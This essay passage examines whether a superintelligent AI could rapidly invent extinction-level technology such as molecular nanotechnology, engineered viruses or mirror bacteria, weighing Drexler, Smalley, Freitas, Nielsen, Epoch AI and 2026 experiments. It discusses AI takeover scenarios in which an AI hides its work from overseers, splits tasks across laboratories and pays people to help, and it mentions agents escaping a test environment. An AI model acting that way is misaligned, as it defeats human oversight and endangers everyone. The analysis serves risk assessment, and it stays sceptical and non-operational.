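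Nielsen suggests a way to tell when thinking alone can produce a new technology. Even a scientist with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power could not work out that human beings are built from DNA, because that depends on accidents of history, and somebody has to look. Medicine, psychology and climate science are full of such facts. Thinking alone can achieve much more where people already have a very accurate theory that covers the relevant facts. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, came from thinking harder about ideas that computer scientists already had.

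Even an accurate theory may be too hard to calculate with. Physicists have tried for about twenty years to derive the behaviour of water from the basic equation of quantum mechanics. As far as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had yet derived even the standard equations for how liquids flow. Some discoveries also need expensive equipment, no matter who makes them. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were extremely clever, but they still had to build an enormous particle accelerator.

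General relativity was a favourable case by Nielsen's test, because astronomers had already recorded how the planets move. The virus in the Sable story is close to the opposite extreme, because its effects depend on many details of human cells that nobody has measured. Molecular nanotechnology probably falls between the two, because physicists know the laws that atoms obey but find them very hard to apply to anything large.

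### Mathematicians and laboratory scientists in 2026

Results from 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, but it has not sped up experimental biology or drug discovery nearly as much. The journalist Peter Hall partly explains the difference in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Programs such as Lean can check formal proofs automatically, so an AI can make many attempts and quickly discard the failures.

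Mathematics has bottlenecks too. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that AI may produce proofs faster than people can understand them and fit them into the rest of the subject. That is a serious problem for mathematicians, but it would not slow down an AI that was working for its own purposes and didn't need people to understand its work.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The most common answer to what held them back most was physical experiments and data collection, named by 24% of all the scientists and 30% of those in the physical sciences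 and engineering.

There are some reasons for caution about these figures. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study did not look at how good the untested hypotheses were. And a backlog can grow even while testing speeds up, if ideas still arrive faster than scientists test them.

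A better AI might also make the backlog matter less by picking out the most promising ideas. In Sina's example, a research group had ten promising ideas a month and could test eight. AI raises the number of ideas to 100, but the laboratory can now test only ten, leaving 90 untested. If five of the 100 are good and the group picks ten at random, it will find a good one about every two months. If an AI could tell which ten were the most promising, the group might find all five every month, ten times as many, with the same equipment. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help scientists choose. The growing backlog suggests that present AI is better at producing ideas than at ruling them out, but this could change.

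Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models how research output would change under various assumptions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities and rises at most 15 to 16 times if AI does every step that isn't physical. Anthropic's researchers call these scenarios, not forecasts. A sixteenfold gain would be astonishing, but a ten-year project would still take seven or eight months, far longer than a week. A field that needs more laboratory work than statistics would presumably gain less.

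This evidence comes from AI that is not superintelligent, helping people who do most of the physical work themselves. It is good evidence that laboratory work becomes the bottleneck when thinking gets faster, but weaker evidence about how much laboratory time a far better thinker would need.

### "It would be smart enough"

Some critics object less to the invention than to the way supporters defend it. If a chemist shows that one method would fail, or a biologist says the experiments would take years, a supporter can answer that a superintelligence would find another way. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little evidence for its conclusion, and its title implies that no evidence could count against that conclusion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are not neutral, since their critics accuse them of doing work that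 will destroy the world, but that doesn't make them wrong.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode gives the extreme version of the argument, in which imaginary speculators say that anything looks physically impossible to someone "800 IQ points too dumb to figure it out". By that reasoning, an AI could travel faster than light, and a friendly superintelligence could protect everyone from any weapon that a hostile one could invent. The argument supports survival as well as it supports extinction, so it is little help in deciding which to expect.

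Nielsen, who takes the danger very seriously, agrees that people are right to be sceptical when someone attributes "Godlike capabilities" to an AI. A superintelligence could not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. He suggests splitting the claim into two questions. The first is whether an all-knowing oracle could name a cheap and simple way to destroy the world, which he calls a recipe for ruin. The answer depends on physics and present technology, not on AI. The second is whether a superintelligence could find such a recipe.

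People have very different intuitions about the oracle's answer. Nielsen finds it worrying that many imaginative scientists think recipes for ruin are plausible. A description of fire would sound ridiculous to someone who had never seen it, since fire sustains and spreads itself and can burn an area the size of a country. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved the form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which very probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. This small chemical novelty transformed the planet, though slowly.

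On the second question, Nielsen's intuition is that a superintelligence could find such a recipe, and he is extremely concerned about it. But he admits this is far from obvious. People may understand so little of what there is to know that AI could speed up science enormously without finding a recipe for ruin for a long time.

Supporters also make a more careful version of the "smart enough" argument, using a comparison with chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict the result, so people might know that they would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. The prediction is safe in chess because the two players start with equal pieces and grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners. Even the best player in the world cannot checkmate anyone with only a king, so to apply the comparison to AI, we need to know what it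 starts with, such as money, laboratories and people willing to help it.

### Epoch AI's proposal

In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed estimating how hard each technology would be to develop under stated assumptions about AI, which could make these disagreements more concrete. An analyst would first define the technology exactly. Epoch AI's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials, and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The analyst would then estimate how long a given number of AIs, with given abilities and equipment, would need to develop it. Changing the assumptions would show which ones matter.

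When an invention requires laboratory work, the time it takes depends partly on how many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. If 50 experiments must be done one after another and each takes two weeks, the work takes nearly two years, no matter how many laboratories the AI can use at once. If there are ten and each takes three days, it takes a month. People who agree about how clever the AI is could still disagree about these numbers, and a biologist or chemist could help settle them.

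Epoch AI admits that almost nobody is doing this kind of work. The one example it names is a solar power study by Damon Binder, who describes a minimal system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build and finds that it could double in size within weeks. The study is useful, but it is about how quickly robots could produce more of something people already know how to make, whereas Premise 4 is about how long it takes to invent something new.

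Earlier studies of future technology usually leave AI out, and studies of AI usually measure its effects in economic terms. Economic growth is a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. Some writers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply very fast. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about what AI could do.

Epoch AI gives two cases that suggest such estimates could be good. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successes and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. Both men also showed that something was possible, which is easier than showing how long it would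 take, and the disagreement over premise 4 is about how long.

In response to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch AI says an analyst can start with something weaker, such as a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the best human experts. If these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A superintelligence might succeed even if they failed, but supporters of the extinction argument would then know that it depended on abilities beyond those of a billion experts, and could try to specify them.

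Nielsen raises a more awkward problem, the danger of publishing paths to disaster. Unlike a study of solar panels, a detailed public study of how to develop a new biological weapon could help somebody build one. So researchers may have to keep some of the most relevant estimates private or publish only rough totals.

The lack of estimates should make both sides less confident. Critics who say that nanotechnology would take even a superintelligence fifty years have usually done no more work to estimate the time than supporters who say it would take a week.

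### Long chains and many routes

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the book as "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises. Relying on a long chain of premises weakens any argument. If five independent premises each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 17%.

Yudkowsky had a reply to this long before the book. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticises the forecaster Nate Silver for breaking Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Six stages at 50% each would give a candidate less than a 2% chance, yet Trump won. Yudkowsky's main objection is that forecasters should estimate the probability of each stage assuming the candidate has already passed all the earlier ones. A candidate who has passed five stages is probably much stronger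 than he first seemed, so his chance of passing the sixth should be higher than 50%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their estimates enough.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a related mistake. Many people are reluctant to give anything a probability above 90%, because it sounds overconfident. If they never do, they can make any event look almost impossible by dividing it into enough stages. Someone who split an ordinary journey to work into twenty steps and gave each a cautious 95% would conclude they had a 36% chance of arriving.

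Supporters point out that there are many possible routes. If five inventions would each be enough, and each has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 41%. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It website that a thousand paths to building something can fail and one success is still enough. Centuries of unworkable flying machines did not prove that aeroplanes were impossible. This is a good reply to a critic who has refuted only one method. It is a weaker reply to doubts about speed, because somebody still has to find the path that works, and for aeroplanes that search took centuries.

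The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that counting routes can mislead in the same way as counting stages. Someone who lists fifty far-fetched routes, and gives each a 2% chance because 0.1% sounds overconfident, will calculate a 64% chance that at least one works.

Both original calculations assume independence, which isn't safe because the same unknown facts affect all the premises and all the routes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that intelligence is very good at getting around practical obstacles. If it is, each of the five premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 32.5% chance. Every premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is 47% instead of the 17% calculated under independence.

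A list of routes is also less impressive when they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI could do nearly all its testing by thought. If it could, each of the five inventions has a 50% chance of working in time, and if it couldn't, none of them works. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 19%, compared with 41% if the inventions were independent.

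One premise can also make another less likely. For example, the longer an invention takes, the more likely people are to notice the AI's plan. If nobody knows how the premises are connected, the chance that five premises at 70% each are all true could be anywhere from zero to 70%. Likewise, the chance that at least one of five routes at 10% each works could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

These calculations are therefore a poor way to settle the argument, but they do suggest why thoughtful people reach such different estimates. People who may seem to disagree about a dozen technologies mostly disagree about whether experiments limit everybody, however intelligent, or a good enough mind can avoid most of them. Someone who takes the second view should give every route a higher chance than someone who takes the first.

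### Does the case need such an invention?

Yudkowsky and Soares say their extinction argument doesn't depend on a sudden new technology. They think people would lose to a superintelligence even if no "win immediately" technology, such as nanotechnology, existed.

Without a sudden new technology, the extinction argument depends on the AI combining several smaller advantages. It can copy itself, work without rest, think much faster than people, break into computers and persuade or pay people to help it. It has to stay hidden, or at least keep people from acting together, long enough to turn those advantages into control. It eventually needs an industry that can run without people. In the Sable story, this takes about three years.

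An argument based on AIs copying software and paying people to do things is a better answer to the charge of magic than any appeal to unknown inventions. Neither step is mysterious, and AI agents have already broken out of a test environment and into another company's computers. This argument also depends much more on how people behave, which people can change. Companies can monitor their AIs, laboratories can check who is ordering what, and governments can investigate a strange disease.

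It still leaves some invention in the story, because Sable needs its virus. To do without any difficult invention, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rely on the more general claim that the more intelligent side wins a long contest. They could be right, but a long contest gives people chances to notice, resist and correct their mistakes, so anyone who gives up the sudden invention should be less certain that everyone would die.

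## Could the nanotechnology in the stories be built?

Molecular nanotechnology is the best-known example of the invention step, and people have worked on it long enough to give some evidence of how hard it is. Arguments about it often mix up three claims: that physics allows such machines, that a superintelligence could build them, and that it could do so in secret within months. The scenario in *AGI Ruin* requires all three. Many sceptics accept that physics allows some version of the machines. People disagree much more about whether a superintelligence could build them, and the third claim has the least support.

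### Drexler's factory

Chemists usually make new molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random, under conditions chosen so that the collisions mostly produce what they want. A living cell has more control when it makes a protein. Its ribosomes join amino acids one at a time, in the order its genes specify, and the finished chain folds into a working shape, but ribosomes can only make proteins.

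In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed a third method, mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot, so that the molecule's position determines where the new bond forms. In principle, a machine could build an object this way, bond by bond, from stiff materials such as diamond.

Drexler imagined this happening inside a factory that might fit on a desk. The smallest devices would make tiny parts, and conveyors would carry them to larger devices that would put them together. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short review of the evidence, lists some of his performance estimates. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and a factory could make a one-kilogram object, or enough equipment to double its own size, in under three hours. Devices this small could work so quickly because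 a moving part a million times smaller can move back and forth about a million times as often.

Unlike Drexler's factories, the machines in *AGI Ruin* live outdoors, like bacteria. Drexler has said that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and according to GiveWell, he considers his analysis of small mobile machines less certain than his analysis of factories. A free-living machine would have to do much of what a factory does and also find its own materials and power.

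### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought no such device could work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced his exchange of letters with Drexler.

Smalley had objected that a machine would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, so a machine only has to put the whole molecule in the right place, as enzymes do.

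Smalley answered the comparison with enzymes by arguing that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel, a crystal of silicon, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and would keep the ingredients apart until each was in position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

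By the end, the disagreement had narrowed to how often a machine gets the intended reaction by pushing the ingredients together, which experiments could test. Two official reviews did not settle it. GiveWell reports that the Royal Society dismissed the idea after a brief discussion. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but thought nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed.

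### Ten months with diamond

In the early 2000s, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle helped start a project to build a factory of this kind. The computational physicist who writes as titotal describes the project in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The group planned to join atoms mechanically on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools at once, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

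One of the group's simulations shows why even the first step is hard. In it, a tool carries two carbon atoms and has to leave them on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away. The atoms attached to the surface easily. But pulling the tool away took a lot of energy, and pulling the atoms off with it took less than leaving them behind. A tool tip containing germanium failed to leave them in four of five runs, and one containing silicon failed every time.

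Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues later ran a more detailed simulation. It took over 100,000 hours of processor time, according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), they reported that the germanium tool worked even at room temperature. It could miss its target by half an ångström in one direction and one ångström in the other and still work. Both distances are less than the gap between neighbouring atoms in diamond. titotal found it surprising that the carbon would end up in the higher-energy position every time, but did not claim to know enough about the method to judge.

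Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had started out as a critic. His team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. Their microscope maps a surface with a fine probe, which works only if its last few atoms are arranged correctly. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged probe by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the probe to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Moriarty's team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but they never placed any carbon on diamond.

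The experiments stopped because nobody could see the surface properly, a problem the simulations had not dealt with. A superintelligence could read about that problem, but not about later ones, because nobody has got far enough to run into them.

Supporters' forecasts of molecular nanotechnology have been too early. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that it would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would come no later than 2010. These errors suggest that people who know the theory well can badly underestimate the practical work. But both forecasts were about human scientists, so they don't show how fast a superintelligence would be.

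### Carbon on silicon

In 2023 titotal called this line of research "fairly dead". It has since revived at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon with a tool that contains germanium, like the one in the old simulations.

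The company reversed the usual microscope arrangement for such work, in which a sharp probe moves over a flat surface. Its researchers scatter tool molecules over a piece of silicon and bring a flat-ended silicon chip towards them, so that a single upright molecule acts as both probe and tool. The molecule carries two carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site, take off the iodine, and line the tool up with the site. They then push the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step until they see that the carbon has moved. They work in a vacuum at about −269°C.

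The procedure worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also made chains of four atoms by adding pairs to ones already on the surface.

Preparing the surface mattered a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool pulled silicon atoms out of the surface in all 63 attempts at −269°C and all 100 at −196°C, and never left any carbon behind.

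These results count against Smalley's main claim. With no enzyme and no water, position determined the reaction nearly every time. But few reactions have been demonstrated so far, and small changes to the tool or the surface can produce a completely different result. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond that had to break was about 1% stronger than the bond that had to hold, so anyone comparing only the bond strengths would have expected failure. Their simulations of the whole movement did agree with the experiments, which gives some hope that better computing can replace some of the laboratory work.

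A factory is a very long way off. At 93% per step, the chance of getting nine steps right in a row is about 52%, and for 100 steps it is less than one in a thousand. Freitas once estimated that a basic self-copying machine would contain about 70 million atoms. Researchers can correct some mistakes, and a good design would tolerate others. But Drexler's devices would also have to perform a million operations a second, without people pausing to check images. The company wants to sell this kind of manufacturing, and it keeps its data private, so outsiders cannot fully check how reliable the method is.

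### Is biology close to the limit?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their defence on living things such as algae, which they think engineers could improve on, so it does not depend on the diamond project having succeeded. The If Anyone Builds It website gives the freely rotating wheel as an example of a design that evolution rarely produces. Wheels are clearly useful, since cells use a molecular one to produce their chemical fuel, yet they seem to have evolved only three times.

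Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that evolution builds with weak materials. They say the forces that keep a protein folded are at most a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond. To show what stronger materials could do, they describe an artificial red blood cell with a shell of diamond or sapphire, which Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It would store gas at 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of the pressure he calculated the shell could withstand, and deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real red blood cells. A person with such cells could hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody knows how to make one, and the design might well fail, but real blood cells are probably far from the limit of what is physically possible.

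Some physicists and chemists dislike the contrast between weak proteins and strong diamond. The atoms along a protein chain are joined by the same strong covalent bonds as in diamond, and it is mainly the folds that depend on weaker forces. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in a footnote. More importantly, weak bonds are useful because they let an enzyme grip a molecule, help it react and then release it, which was the main difficulty for the diamond tool.

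Stiffness is also what would let a machine work with atomic precision, as a commenter called Muireall pointed out below titotal's article. A floppy machine's parts drift, its steps succeed only some of the time, and it needs constant repair. A designer who gives up stiffness to make the chemistry easier may therefore end up with something much like an ordinary cell.

Strong materials also take more energy to build and may need scarce elements. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, examined three designs for diamond-like machines. Wood holds roughly a tenth as much energy as the same volume of diamond, so machines that fed on plants might run out of energy before they had used all the carbon. The designs were 4–8% sulphur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make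 copying up to 41 times slower. Two of the designs were also more than half silicon. Machines that built themselves from air would have even more trouble, because air contains almost no sulphur or silicon.

A designer might avoid many of these shortages by choosing different materials. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues more generally that there are so many possible designs that ruling them all out would take a very robust proof. This seems right, and titotal largely agrees, putting the chance that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible above 95%, though nobody knows how much more impressive it could be.

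Yudkowsky has moved in the same direction. In a November 2023 comment, he said he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond mechanically. The new phrase covers many more materials, which makes the claim more likely to be true but also makes it harder to estimate how long the work would take.

### How fast could replicators consume the biosphere?

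The paper by Freitas also estimates how quickly self-copying machines could turn all living things into more machines. If they start with a total mass *M*₀ and copy themselves continuously, their mass after a time *t* is

*M* = *M*₀ e^(*t*/τ), so that *t* = τ ln(*M*/*M*₀),

where τ is the copying time. Freitas estimated that a machine of 70 million atoms, with two arms that each made a million placements a second, could copy itself in about 100 seconds. One such machine would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and the carbon in living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. The logarithm of the ratio is about 76, so the whole process would take about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

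Freitas did not expect it to go that fast. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the formula assumes the machines never wear out. They would also need time to travel. They would take about a month to cover the Earth if they drifted on the wind from a single starting point, though releasing them in a million places could cut that to 40 minutes.

The problem of heat would be harder to get around. Freitas assumed that the work would release about 100 million joules per kilogram. The Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter, so the total would be 5 × 10²³ joules. The planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. If it were 4°C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more and lose the heat in about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which is how Freitas got his figure of about 20 months. He chose 4°C because he thought people would immediately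 notice any greater warming. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect. Much more efficient chemistry might release only a thousandth of the heat, but he knew of no design that could achieve this.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite a different result from the same paper, about airborne machines that run on sunlight and could black out the sky in less than three days. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that Freitas wrongly took this to be the fastest possible rate. He assumed that most of a machine's mass would be shielding, because *Nanosystems* had cautiously assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Other assumptions in his paper make the estimated rate too fast, so Yudkowsky and Soares treat the result as a middle estimate. They suggest that the true limit, starting from one machine, could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

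If they are right about the shielding, the machines could be lighter and copy themselves faster, but travel and heat would still limit them. To get from one starting point to the other side of the Earth in three hours, the machines would have to travel at about 1,850 metres a second, nearly twice the highest speed Freitas considered. If they released 100 million joules per kilogram and finished in thirty days, his heat formula implies that the Earth's surface would reach about 65°C. The fast end of the range therefore requires far more efficient chemistry as well as lighter machines.

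The scenario in *AGI Ruin* avoids most of these limits, because the machines only have to poison people. They would need so little material that nobody would notice their heat and a shortage of sulphur would hardly matter. But they would still have to multiply inside the body, because one inhaled machine would not be enough. By Freitas's figures, a machine a thousandth of a millimetre wide weighs hundreds of thousands of times less than the dose of toxin that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

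Freitas examined several kinds of outbreak and concluded that people could detect each one early if they were watching for it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. His estimates are therefore reassuring only if somebody makes that effort before the machines arrive.

### What could a million superintelligences do?

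Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* project, replied to titotal that the failure of the diamond project missed the main question. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years. They compared their estimates in the comments:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Physics allows a diamond-like factory that copies itself | 80% | 0–10% |
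| Physics allows some impressive self-copying machine, in any material | 95% | above 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build a powerful one in a few years | about 50% | probably not |
| The one they build is diamond-like | about 5% | no figure |

In the second row, Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more impressive than ordinary life, while titotal meant only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses. Kokotajlo gives a low figure for a diamond-like machine because he thinks the best material would probably take far more work than one that was good enough.

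Kokotajlo called his 50% a wild guess, but he gave a reason for it. Nobody knows how much insight, computing power and experimental work the job would take. It could be ten times what people have put in so far or many billions of times as much, so a sensible guess should be spread over many powers of ten. A million superintelligences could supply what is needed across a good part of that range.

The chance of success depends heavily on which resource runs short. Suppose building the nanotechnology could take anywhere from ten to a trillion times the effort so far, with each tenfold range equally likely. If the AIs could supply a million times the effort so far, they would have about a 45% chance of success. If experiments were the scarce resource and the AIs could run only a hundred times as many, the chance would be about 9%.

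titotal thought that experiments would be the bottleneck, because AIs that relied on human technicians would have to work at human speed, and people would first have to build any automated laboratory that replaced them. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them could build one in a couple of years, perhaps less.

The 2026 experiments give each of them some support. The first step of the old plan proved possible on a different surface and with a different tool, as Kokotajlo's argument would suggest. However, it came about 18 years after Moriarty's team started work, and the paper by Cowie and colleagues has 47 authors.

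DNA and proteins may offer an easier route. Researchers can already fold DNA into boxes and other shapes, and one team has used a DNA robot against tumours in mice. Drexler prefers to begin with soft biological machines and use them to build harder ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares propose something similar with ribosomes. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, told GiveWell he was sceptical that soft machines could lead to hard ones. titotal asks how a soft robot would stop two tools from sticking together, a problem the old simulations predicted for the diamond tools. Nobody has built a soft robot that can do this.

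The first superintelligences might also not be clever enough to design nanotechnology. One reply to *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggests that an AI running on existing chips might need much more hardware first, which could take years to build.

### Could it happen in secret within months?

Kokotajlo's 50% does not apply to the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, because he assumed a few years and a great deal of willing human help, and the AI in that scenario has neither. He told titotal that the work would probably be significantly harder in secret. If only one in five of the successes he imagined could also happen in secret and within months, the probability for that scenario would be 10%.

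The specialists who spoke to GiveWell thought it extremely unlikely that dangerous abilities would surprise a close observer, unless a secret "Manhattan Project" developed them. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. A superintelligence might hide its work better than a government could, for instance by giving each of many laboratories only a small part of it.

How easily an AI could hide this work depends on the route. If it followed the Ottawa company's approach, it would need vacuum chambers, extreme cold, custom microscopes and specially made molecules, so it would have trouble passing the work off as routine. A secret project would do better to start with proteins, which are much easier to order without attracting attention. But nobody has yet started from proteins and built the hard machines that this route is supposed to produce.

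Yudkowsky and Soares guess on the If Anyone Builds It website that testing would not take very long, but the record so far doesn't support that guess. Moriarty's team learned that diamond was unworkable by trying to work with it, and the researchers in Ottawa needed hundreds of attempts to find out how reliable their tools were. A far better thinker would surely need fewer attempts, but to finish in secret within months, it would have to succeed in very few, even at the many later steps that nobody has tried.

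## What could self-replicating technology do without a leap in invention?

Self-replicating technology is anything deliberately made or modified that produces copies of itself, whether an organism, a program or a factory. An AI that could not design molecular machines might still use things that already copy themselves, such as bacteria, viruses and computer worms. Some people who worry about extinction prefer to base their arguments on self-replicating technology of this kind rather than on nanotechnology, because it seems to require less speculation.

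### Why a small start can be enough

If a population starts with *N*₀ members and doubles every *T* days, its size after *t* days is

*N* = *N*₀·2^(*t*/*T*).

Going from one copy to eight billion takes 33 doublings, or about 14 weeks if each doubling takes three days. Starting with a thousand copies would save only ten doublings, or a month. An actor with a replicator therefore needs little wealth or power at the beginning, which is why replicators appeal to anyone arguing for premise 4. Destroying 99.9% of the copies would likewise gain defenders only a month if the rest kept growing at the old rate.

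In practice the rate changes. Suppose each member produces *b* copies a day on average and dies at a rate of *d* a day. Then

*T* = ln 2/(*b* − *d*),

and if *d* is larger than *b*, the population shrinks. Shortages of food or energy lower *b*. Immune systems, predators and medicines raise *d*. Detection has no direct effect on either number, but people can't start using countermeasures until they know there is something to counter.

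A replicator also runs out of places to spread. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, where each case at first infects three other people and everyone mixes evenly, about 6% of people never catch the disease. With today's world population, that would be nearly 500 million people, even if nobody tried to avoid infection.

### Engineered pandemics

The usual substitute for nanotechnology is a disease designed to spread widely and kill. Sable uses one, and Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, takes one as his main example. The villain in Nielsen's version is a human member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for help. Nielsen uses the story to work through common objections, not as proof.

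Some people doubt that such a virus could exist. Nielsen answers that each property it would need is found in some existing virus, and that scientists are slowly getting better at combining these properties. He admits that nobody knows whether one virus could have them all.

Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo as a counterexample to the view that nobody would want to end the world. This Japanese cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with real scientific expertise, and its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their several chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. Nielsen worries that AI could make it much easier for such groups to become competent. That seems right, but the case also shows that a rich organisation with trained scientists and no scruples can fall far short of its plans.

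Nielsen most respects the objection that society would respond as it usually does. Governments would control the relevant equipment, companies would screen orders, and the police would investigate, all with help from AI. He expects this to work well for a while but has doubts about the longer run, because AI may improve faster than institutions can adapt and defending against a simple weapon can be much harder than building it.

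Nielsen's standard for ruin is lower than extinction. A "recipe for ruin" in his sense need only kill, say, more than 90% of people, and he says that none is known yet. Killing 90% would leave about 800 million people alive, though Nielsen points out that war and failed infrastructure could then kill many of them. *AGI Ruin* includes a further step, in which all the remaining survivors die, and that step has no historical precedent. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, about 3% of everyone alive.

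### Mirror life

A more exotic organism might overcome the limits that stop ordinary diseases. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had spent years hoping to make such an organism, and they write that most of the group initially doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk. They concluded that nobody should create them, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they are not dangerous.

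Their argument goes through the limits on growth one at a time:

- **Food.** Mirror bacteria could not use many ordinary nutrients, because the molecules would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and many common bacteria can live on those alone. Adamala and colleagues think there are enough of them in many natural environments, including inside animals.
- **Immunity.** Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells display to each other, and did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.
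- **Predators.** The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.
- **Countermeasures.** Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and some farmland, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem on Earth.

A badly fed organism could still spread if it had few predators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary soil bacterium produces one copy a day and dies at a rate of one a day, so its numbers stay level. A mirror version finds less to eat and produces only 0.3 copies a day, but with few predators it dies at a rate of 0.1 a day. Its numbers double every three and a half days. If food is even scarcer and it produces only 0.05 copies a day, it dies out. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium because none exists.

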